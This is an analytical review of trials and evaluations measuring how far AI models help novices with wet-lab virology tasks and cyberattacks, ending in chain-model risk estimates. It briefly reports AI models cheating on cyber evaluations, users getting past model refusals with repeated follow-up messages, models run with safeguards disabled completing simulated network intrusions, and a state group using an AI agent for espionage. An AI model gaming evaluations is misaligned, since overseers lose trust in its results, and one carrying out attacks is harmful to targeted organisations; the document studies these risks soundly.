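The largest laboratory trial of AI help for novices took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt some of the work involved in making a virus. About half of them had AI models as well as the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported that those with AI were no more likely to finish the main tasks than those without it.

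That result is closer to what Olvera would expect than what Brent and McKelvey would. But very few people in either group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a useful amount of help.

### How the trial worked

The trial counted people as novices if they had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most participants were undergraduates and half studied a biological science, so many already knew some of the vocabulary. The trial is therefore a better guide to what science students could do than to the abilities of students in other fields.

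The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The trial then ran for 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had to work alone and were not allowed to study the tasks at home.

The AI group could use the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as well as GPT-5 after its release in August. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions. The internet group could use search engines, online textbooks, scientific papers and videos, and could read forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked AI tools for this group, including the AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 reported using AI occasionally anyway, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

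Participants had five tasks. The first was a warm-up in measuring tiny amounts of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The last was measuring the amount of genetic material in a sample. Participants got a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included some they did not need. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

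Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups' samples together, so the graders did not know who had used AI. The researchers had registered their main outcome, the share of people who completed all three core tasks, in advance, which stopped them from choosing a more flattering one later. They lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended, but before they knew which group anyone was in.

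The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, partly funded the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. These companies might prefer a finding that their models add little risk. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design, and the hidden grading would have made it hard for anyone to bias the results.

### Four successes against five

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, so this is not good evidence that AI made people worse at the tasks.

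Before the trial, the researchers used pilot work to estimate how many people would succeed at each core task. The table compares those estimates with the actual results.

| Task | Expected, internet and AI | Observed, internet and AI | Observed risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% and 58% | 55% and 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% and 85.5% | 18% and 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
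| Producing the virus | 42% and 63% | 12% and 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| All three | 18.8% and 40.4% | 6.6% and 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The researchers expected AI to help most with assembling DNA, which begins with a lot of computer work, and least with growing cells. The results were almost the reverse. The AI group had its clearest lead in growing cells, even though that task takes careful handling and the ability to see whether cells look healthy.

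This fits poorly with the idea that models help mainly with know-how that people can write down. The participants' chats suggest that the models got some of that know-how wrong, which may explain the result. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the right ones at about the same rate.

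The AI group's lead in growing cells was close to statistical significance, as chance alone would produce a lead that large about 6% of the time. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and its successful members typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without it, a difference that Hong and colleagues report as significant (P = 0.025).

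That last figure needs some caution because the researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit from AI. A two-sided test, which also allows for AI making performance worse, would double the P value to about 0.05, the usual cut-off for significance. The researchers also did not correct for testing several tasks, which makes at least one significant result more likely by chance. AI probably did help people grow cells, but this trial alone does not establish it.

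The same few people tended to succeed at more than one task. In the internet group, nine people produced the virus and 14 assembled the DNA. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the other, one or two people would probably have done both, but five did. In the AI group, 14 people produced the virus and 12 assembled the DNA, so about two would have done both by chance, but four did. Nobody could attempt the virus without first growing the cells, so everyone who did both completed all three tasks.

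The main result therefore depends on a handful of unusually able or persistent people. Random assignment splits them evenly on average, but with so few of them, one group could easily get two or three more than the other.

### What the trial was too small to show

Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 14 and 31 participants would have succeeded, and the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Forecasters' median predictions were lower, at 12% and 27%, or about nine and 21 successes. Only five participants in the internet group and four in the AI group succeeded, so the trial had much less statistical power than its designers had intended.

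Five people in the internet group succeeded, so the AI group would have needed about 13 successes for its lead to be statistically significant, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

The trial contradicts the forecasts if uplift is measured as a difference in success rates, but not if it is measured as a ratio. The median forecasts implied that AI would add 15 percentage points to the success rate. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −10 to +7 points, so a gain that large is very unlikely. But the forecasts also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the interval for the risk ratio, whose upper limit is 2.62. The forecasters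 were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but they could still have been right about the ratio.

To anyone worried about rare attackers, the ratio between success rates matters more than the difference in percentage points, which can look minor even when a small number of successes doubles.

A trial would have to be much larger to settle the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 250 people in each group. They could instead choose tasks that more novices can complete, but easier tasks would be a weaker guide to the difficult work that worries people.

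### Combining the tasks

Because so few people completed the whole sequence, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model, which accounted for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all.

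The researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial. Such post hoc analyses deserve less trust because researchers can try several and report the one they like best. Hong and colleagues guarded against this by publishing the results of four versions of the model, which gave broadly similar pooled estimates. But all four used the same 153 people, so their agreement does not make up for the small number of successes.

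The statistical model estimates a 1.32-fold gain for the three core tasks together, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. That is well below the nearly threefold gain that would come from multiplying a 1.42-fold gain on each task. AI seems to have done little for the DNA task, and people who completed one task were already more likely to complete the others. The best guess is that mid-2025 AI models gave novices modest help, though the data also fit no help at all or a doubling.

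The researchers also split the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group led at 21 steps, all but the final step of the DNA task. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account of the trial, gives the count as 16 of 17.) This is much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person has to pass each step of a task to reach the next, so a group that starts ahead will tend to stay ahead.

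The result also depends on where the researchers set the thresholds. They had registered a halfway mark for each task in advance, and ten people in each group reached the one for virus production.

Still, the AI group seems to have started more tasks and got further with them. Some of them might have finished with more than eight weeks, which would make that progress important. It matters less if the same difficult last step would have stopped them all.

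### Why people preferred YouTube

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that video shows better than text how to handle equipment or judge the health of cells. This supports the library argument, because the videos were free and available to everyone. However, YouTube was compared with each model separately, so people who preferred AI could split their votes between three companies' products, while those who preferred videos mostly had one obvious choice.

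People in the AI group used the models a lot, sending an average of 23 prompts a day, but between the second week and the eighth they became less convinced that AI was helping them. Over the same period, people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. The two groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so the AI users were probably not just tired of the work.

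Heavier use of the models was associated with slightly more success at growing cells, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out either a substantial benefit or none. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. People who did upload photographs were no more likely to succeed, but they may have uploaded them because their experiments were going badly.

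The participants may have been poor at getting help from AI. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote an account of its lessons, published by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems. He points out that a trial like this measures what the model can do and how well people use it together. If people are slow to learn, or if someone later builds better tools around the same model, the trial will understate the help the model could eventually give.

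### What the trial left out

Active Site provided participants with materials and a laboratory. The tasks were separate, so participants never had to combine them into one project, and the researchers had simplified some tasks, especially the DNA task. These conditions made success easier than it would be for someone working alone in secret.

The task was also harder because participants had 156 hours in total, could not ask anyone for advice, and had less reason than a determined attacker to care about the result. Some who failed might have succeeded with another two months.

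The 5% and 7% success rates are therefore weak evidence of how many people could complete a real project. The comparison between the groups is more reliable, because both worked under the same conditions. But it too might have been different if the trial had included the missing stages. A model might be very useful for planning a laboratory, or it might make no difference to someone who cannot get the materials.

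### What forecasters expected

While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict its results: 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the predictions with the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

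| Group | Median forecast, internet | Median forecast, AI | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists were the least accurate at predicting how many novices would succeed. Like the scientists who estimated learning times for Jia and colleagues, they may have forgotten how hard the work was to learn. But the virologists expected AI to increase the success rate by only about a third, which is close to the pooled estimate. Their accuracy on this question may be luck, since there were only 17 of them.

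The forecasters also estimated the chance that a human-caused disease outbreak, whether accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. Sixty-five people answered again after seeing the trial's results, and their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not explain the whole change.

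The forecasters then considered a hypothetical repeat in which the AI group succeeded five times as often as the internet group (25% versus 5%). On that assumption, their median estimate of the outbreak risk roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

### A second look at the DNA task

The trial's results seemed to support the view that practical skill is the main barrier. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials for the DNA task, and Hong and colleagues recorded that 56 requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so most of the failures appeared to happen at the laboratory bench.

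Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, dispute this. Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, noticed that many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right. They checked the laboratory notebooks for what each person had used in their last attempt. By that measure, only 29 of the 60 used a combination and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded, about twice the rate under the original coding.

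If the rest of the 60 had also had workable plans and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be about a third of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet group. On this reading, AI failed to help mainly because it gave bad advice, and a better model could help much more.

The figure of 25 is probably too high, because people who chose the right combination may also have been more careful or more able than the others, which would have helped them in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway, and say the success rate may be "as high as" 41%.

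Using the last attempt could also raise the figure. Someone might choose a workable combination, spoil the work at the bench, wrongly blame the combination and switch to an unworkable one. The recoding would count that person as having chosen badly, although poor technique caused the first failure. Anyone who succeeded, by contrast, must have ended with a workable combination. Counting everyone who ever tried a workable combination would avoid this problem.

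The counts of 60, 29 and 12 also cover only the AI group. Many people in that group ended up with a bad plan, but the counts don't show whether they would have planned better or worse without AI. At least 14 people in the internet group must have found a workable combination, because 14 completed the task. If most of the others in the internet group chose badly, the models made little difference to planning, but if most chose well, the models may have done harm. Recoding the internet group's notebooks in the same way would help settle this.

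Even on the most favourable reading, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. Bad advice and poor technique each seem to have stopped more than half of the people who got far enough to face it.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they give better answers to badly written questions. These improvements in the advice make greater uplift more likely in a future trial, but they do not show how many more novices would succeed, since a beginner can still misuse a correct answer.

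SecureBio had already argued in an October 2026 article that people exaggerate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is, and Mak was an author of both articles. This is another reason for an independent team to repeat the recoding for both groups, though it does not make the counts wrong.

### The pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) was a smaller trial, also with novices. The participants were ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Everyone attempted the same harmless three-day task and could try twice.

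On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without had finished. A laboratory test then confirmed that three people with AI and two without had made the intended product. If AI made no difference, a first-attempt result at least this favorable to the AI group would still occur by chance about one time in four.

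The researchers call the study a pilot and say it was too small to give a statistically significant result. They also let an expert help people who got stuck, so the success rates do not show what novices could do alone. That help may also have narrowed the gap between the groups, since people without AI were more likely to need it.

The observations are more useful than the totals. In sessions before the main study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice. Its instructions often included pressing a red button on machines that had none. The version in the main study seemed to avoid this problem, but users complained that its answers were too long and slowed them down.

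Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies of this kind should focus on describing how people use AI, because laboratory work varies too much for formal statistical tests. The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports this, since its chats and notebooks were more informative than its main result. But description cannot replace a large comparison, because observing a novice can show how a model misleads them but not how often that changes the outcome.

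### The British government's tests

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, covers models released up to October 2025. It found that people without a scientific background who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with those who used only the internet. The confidence interval was 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

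Because this is a ratio of odds, the size of the gain depends on what share of people succeeded without AI. If 5% of the internet group wrote a feasible procedure, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 20% of the AI group did. If 20% of the internet group did, the figure for the AI group would be about 54%. The institute's chapter on chemistry and biology doesn't give either group's success rate or the number of participants.

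This was also a written task, like those in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. The institute went further than most paper trials by checking some AI-written procedures in a real laboratory, and found that they could work. But it notes that non-experts generally find such procedures hard to follow, so a beginner may still fail with a procedure that works for a trained scientist.

The institute also reports that in its internal studies, novices with an AI model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The chapter does not give a success rate, name the models or describe a comparison group for this work, though the institute says it hopes to publish more.

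Without those details, the finding is compatible with almost any amount of uplift. In the Active Site trial, four novices with AI completed the whole core sequence, so novices with AI "can succeed" there too, but five completed it without AI. The link between use and success is also hard to interpret, because the model may have helped the people who used it most, or more determined people may have asked more questions and worked harder. Hong and colleagues found no clear link of this kind.

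The institute also tested models without a human user and found that the best scored almost 90% higher than experts on questions about experiments that had gone wrong. In mid-2025, models beat experts in its tests for the first time on troubleshooting questions with photographs. Active Site's participants used models of the same generation at about the same time but gained much less than those scores would suggest.

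The institute found that models could look up the DNA sequences for a design but struggled to put a complete design together. For example, they joined the pieces in the wrong order. The models also gave Active Site's participants poor help with similar work. A test that breaks a job into separate questions can miss this kind of failure.

### No published trial with 2026 models

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial in which novices used a 2026 model. Companies release models much faster than researchers can run such trials. Righetti notes in his account for METR that companies launched four major models while the Active Site trial was running. That trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. He thinks a shortage of people who can run such studies is a bigger obstacle than money, and he proposes a large trial about every six months,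 with quicker tests of models released in between.

That schedule works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards when a later trial finds a problem. Righetti acknowledges that it would not work for releases that cannot be undone, such as open-weight models.

After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median prediction that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They answered before Rodriguez and colleagues reported that newer models give better advice, so some of them might now predict higher figures. A repeat of the same size would almost certainly detect a rise to 25%, but it would have almost no chance of distinguishing the predicted 7% from the 6.6% who succeeded without AI in 2025.

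## Cyberattacks, where the model can carry out the steps itself

In the laboratory trials, the models gave advice and people did the work. In a cyberattack, a model can also do much of the work, because breaking into a computer system is mostly typing commands, writing programs and reading the results.

The argument that AI adds little to what is already public should be strong for cyberattacks. Manuals, courses and ready-made attack tools have been public for decades, partly because security staff need them to test their own systems. Some attackers, known as "script kiddies", run other people's programs without the skill to write them.

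The argument that practical skill limits misuse is weaker for cyberattacks than for biology, because attackers don't have to keep cells alive or measure out tiny amounts of liquid. They still need judgement, for instance to work out why an attempt failed, but they can often try again within seconds. Researchers can also test a whole attack instead of just a plan, by building a practice network, letting people or models attack it, and seeing which of them get in.

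### People with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized controlled trial with 157 participants, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The participants ranged from novices to technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI. The challenges included three complete attack chains, from the first step to the attacker's goal.

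AI made little measurable difference to how many people completed the chains, and the estimates were generally not statistically significant at any skill level. But almost everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, so a useful amount of help could have gone undetected, as in Active Site's laboratory trial.

On the easiest chain, which is more informative, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. The gain among novices could be quite uncertain. If, hypothetically, 38% of 40 novices with AI completed the chain and 20% of 40 without it did, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −2 to +38 points.

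Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given people enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. That early help matters for people who might have given up after a few confusing pages and so don't appear in the studies of convicted terrorists. If AI mainly gets beginners started, it could increase the number of serious attempts even if most still fail.

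Novices who finished a challenge were also 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Neither figure was statistically significant, and comparing only the people who finished loses some of the benefit of random assignment. Refusals also held some participants back. Half of those with AI encountered at least one refusal, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the models as the public could use them, and people using models without safeguards might have done better.

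A smaller trial also found that AI helped novices. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues gave some of their 38 novices code written by AI models from mid-2025, while others had only the internet. Over 101 attempts at eight tasks, people with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which compared results task by task, also found a benefit, but it was not statistically significant. Weaker participants gained the most, though some of that may be chance, since people who do unusually badly in one attempt tend to do better in another.

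Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge at NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking competition, compared with 46% of teams without AI. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. But the organisers did not randomly assign teams to use AI, and the people who chose to enter with it may have been more skilled or more committed.

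All three results suggest that weaker participants gain more, whereas in Anthropic's trials the more knowledgeable chemists gained more from the model. Quick feedback may explain the difference. Novices who cannot judge a piece of code can run it to see whether it works, but they may not discover a flaw in a laboratory procedure for weeks. Feedback does not help everyone, though. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that less expert players often fell into "answer shopping", repeatedly asking the model in the hope of a better reply. Others with little or no experience used the model to learn what they were missing, and solved challenges they could not otherwise have attempted.

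### The same challenges with an agent

An AI agent is a model connected to software tools, so it can run a command, look at the result and decide what to do next. Four of the RAND researchers later gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models write and run software on a user's computer. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. Human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers included no real security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

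RAND published the trial in May 2026 and this follow-up in June, so the trial's result was almost immediately out of date as a guide to current risk. The trial is still useful evidence about what people could do with the chatbots of 2025.

The later study used newer models (Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6) and had them act instead of advise. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving one group of novices a 2026 model that only answers questions and another group an agent built on a 2025 model.

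Sperisen and colleagues conclude that these attacks are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. They may be right, but they ran the agent themselves rather than testing novices. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices using models often did worse than the models alone. That could happen here too, although users with less to do have fewer chances to make mistakes. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model build on progress that a different model had left on the target system, so not every attempt started from a clean system.

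### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI tests models on longer attacks in simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one, "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that it would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

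A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better by chance nearly one time in five. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which is built around industrial systems, gave clearer evidence of progress. The earlier version never completed it, while the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts.

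Both simulations were easier than many real attacks. The model began with access to a network that nobody was defending, and setting off an alarm had no consequences.

AISI then built a harder simulation, "Zero Energy", which has stronger security and no planted route in. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. AISI announced on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of successful runs.

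| Simulation | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra exclude one that an unrelated technical fault cut short. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

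A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they still had no login details. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team. But AISI thinks a larger budget, better tools or human guidance could improve the results, and calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading them as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

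"Hardened" can mean different things in these tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from September 2026, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Counts of completed runs can also mislead, because a model that cheats can pass a test without the skill the test is meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

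None of these simulations measures uplift, because no person took part and there was no comparison group. They show how much of an attack someone could hand over to a model. An attacker would still have to obtain a capable model without effective safeguards, choose a target, gain initial access and avoid being caught. A skilled person might also guide the model to a better result than it would reach alone.

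### A real espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to spy on companies and government agencies (summarised in CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic*). Anthropic said the group targeted about 30 organisations in September 2025 and broke into a handful. The company also said that 80–90% of the operation ran without direct human control, and called it the first documented case of a large cyberattack carried out mainly by an AI model.

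If people did only 10–20% of the work, and their time was the only limit, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. This is an upper bound, because people may have made the hardest decisions, and a model can take thousands of routine actions that add little.

The security analyst Michał Woźniak thought Anthropic had exaggerated, and described the episode as advanced automation rather than genuine intelligence. But the misuse risk depends mainly on whether the group could have done as much with the automated tools hackers already had, not on whether the model was intelligent. Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, thought the case showed AI doing work that had once required skilled hackers. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because Anthropic did not name the targets or say what data the attackers might have taken. The company could gain from showing its product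 is powerful, though it also had to admit that spies had used it.

The case provides little evidence about novices, since a state-sponsored group presumably had skilled hackers already. It is better evidence that AI can help existing attackers do more.

The NCSC noted a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. It said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the AI tools gave them no capabilities that ordinary attackers lacked. The attacks had, however, become faster, more persistent and cheaper. Even if AI added no knowledge beyond what libraries already offer, organisations would still face more attacks.

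The FBI went further in a warning about one AI agent platform, quoted in Human Events' *EU hit by cyber attack after FBI warning*. It said the platform let people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. The two agencies' statements are compatible, because a capability that is ordinary for an experienced criminal can be new to a beginner. But the FBI's statement describes what the platform makes possible and doesn't show how many of its users were beginners. Investigators often don't know who the attackers were. TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* reports that researchers linked an attack on the Commission to an AI security-testing tool, but nobody had confirmed who was responsible.

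### The cost of knowing and the cost of doing

A library lowers the cost of knowing how to do something. An agent also lowers the cost of doing it.

Suppose a beginner wants to move a small shop's website to a new server, and would need 30 hours to learn how from books and 10 hours to do it. A chatbot that cut the learning to 3 hours would reduce the total from 40 hours to 13. Even a perfect chatbot could not reduce it below 10, because the beginner would still have to do the work. An agent that needed only an hour of supervision would reduce the total to about one hour, and the beginner might learn almost nothing.

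If an expert has to move 50 websites, a chatbot that only explains saves no time, because the expert has nothing to learn. The job still takes 500 hours, but with the agent it takes 50 hours. Advice mainly helps people who lack knowledge, while a tool that does the work also helps experts. This could explain why the NCSC saw more attacks without seeing new capabilities.

1a3orn's substitution test still works for agents, but the closest substitute is now a hired hacker rather than a textbook. A hired hacker costs much more than $168 and may refuse, cheat the customer or talk to the police. Ready-made attack programs blur the line between advice and execution somewhat, because they also do work for their users. But when such a program fails, an unskilled user may be stuck, whereas an agent can look for the cause and write a new version.

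Companies describe cyber risk both as a model explaining how to carry out an attack and as a model carrying it out itself. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) warned that models could turn complex knowledge into plain instructions, and tested whether Amazon's model would apply that knowledge. OpenAI defines its highest level of cyber risk partly by whether a model given only a high-level goal can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets.

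When an agent runs on its developer's own computers, the developer has a chance to notice an attack in progress and stop it. A library has no such control, and neither does the developer of an open-weight model. AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It warned that this finding did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By December, AISI thought that in 2027 open-weight models might become comparable in capability to the Astra models, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

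### How far biology allows the same change

Some biological work also takes place on a computer, and agents can do part of it. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that AI might cut one kind of DNA design from weeks to days, mainly because agents could search databases and use specialist software on their own. But the models it tested could not reliably complete the whole design.

In laboratory work, a language model can still only give advice. It cannot handle samples or make cells grow faster, which also limits how much it can gain from trial and error. If each attempt at a task has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. An agent working on a practice network might make all five attempts within a few days, but if each attempt takes three weeks in a laboratory, five in a row take about three and a half months.

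Paying another laboratory to do the work would remove the need for practical skill, and an agent could help with the paperwork. But people could hire laboratories before AI, so the agent adds risk only to the extent that it helps arrange the job. The laboratory's staff can also ask what the work is for and refuse it.

Automated laboratories could make a bigger difference, because a model might control the equipment directly. Olvera pointed out that, for now, they need specialists to set them up. Even if a model could operate every machine, the laboratory's owner would still supply the materials and decide who could use it.

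## From better answers to a change in risk

The trials measured how well people or models performed a task. A chain model can turn such results into an estimate of risk by dividing an attack into stages and estimating how many people pass each one.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, introduced a simple version for biology that runs from an actor's intent to a biological event. In its most basic form, a chain model is a single multiplication:

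Expected successes = people who try × chance of passing stage 1 × chance of passing stage 2 × … × chance of passing the last stage

### A chain with four stages

Suppose 200 people per decade attempt some harmful project. One in ten makes a workable plan, one in five of those gets the materials, one in twenty of those completes the practical work, and half of those carry out the attack before anyone stops them. The expected number of successes is 200 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.1 per decade, or one per century. The table shows how this number changes when AI changes some of these invented figures.

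| Situation | People who try | Plan | Materials | Practical work | Attack | Successes per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 200 | 10% | 20% | 5% | 50% | 0.1 |
| AI quadruples the share with a workable plan | 200 | 40% | 20% | 5% | 50% | 0.4 |
| The same, but nobody can do the practical work | 200 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| AI quadruples the share with a plan, and twice as many people try | 400 | 40% | 20% | 5% | 50% | 0.8 |
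| AI raises every pass rate by half | 200 | 15% | 30% | 7.5% | 75% | 0.5 |

Quadrupling the pass rate at one stage quadruples the number of successes if everything else stays the same, but it has no effect if another stage stops everyone, which is what the blocker test is meant to detect. The last row shows that modest help at every stage can matter more than a lot of help at one, so a trial that tests a single stage could miss most of a model's effect.

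Doubling the pass rate has the same effect at an easy stage as at a hard one, but an easy stage has less room to improve. The share who carry out the attack, 50%, could at most double, while the share who complete the practical work, 5%, could in principle rise twentyfold. This helps explain why *Who Should We Fear More* finds that when stages differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do.

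The second row assumes that the 60 extra people with a workable plan are as good at the later stages as the 20 who would have had one anyway. If the extra 60 passed those stages only a quarter as often, the total would rise from 0.1 to 0.175 rather than to 0.4.

### Rare but very large harms

The expected harm is the number of successes from the chain multiplied by the average harm per success. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) points out that AI could increase the probability of harm, its consequences, or both.

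Suppose one kind of attack happens 100 times a year and kills one person each time, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year and would kill a million people. If AI made both 10% more likely, the first would kill ten more people a year and the second would kill an average of 100 more. Almost nobody would notice the second increase, because in most centuries the attack would not happen.

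This is why a small change in a small probability can justify concern. But probabilities this small are very hard to check. Telling a yearly risk of 0.1% from one of 0.2% by counting events would take thousands of years, so any figure for the risk has to come from judgements about how likely each stage is. Errors in a few of those judgements can easily make a negligible risk look large, or a large one look negligible.

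### Novices and trained people

Novices far outnumber trained people but are much further from success. Which group matters more depends on how many difficult steps a project has. Suppose 10,000 novices and one trained person attempt a project, and each novice has a 10% chance of passing each step, while the trained person has a 90% chance.

| Difficult steps | Expected successes, 10,000 novices | Expected successes, one trained person |
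|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.59 |
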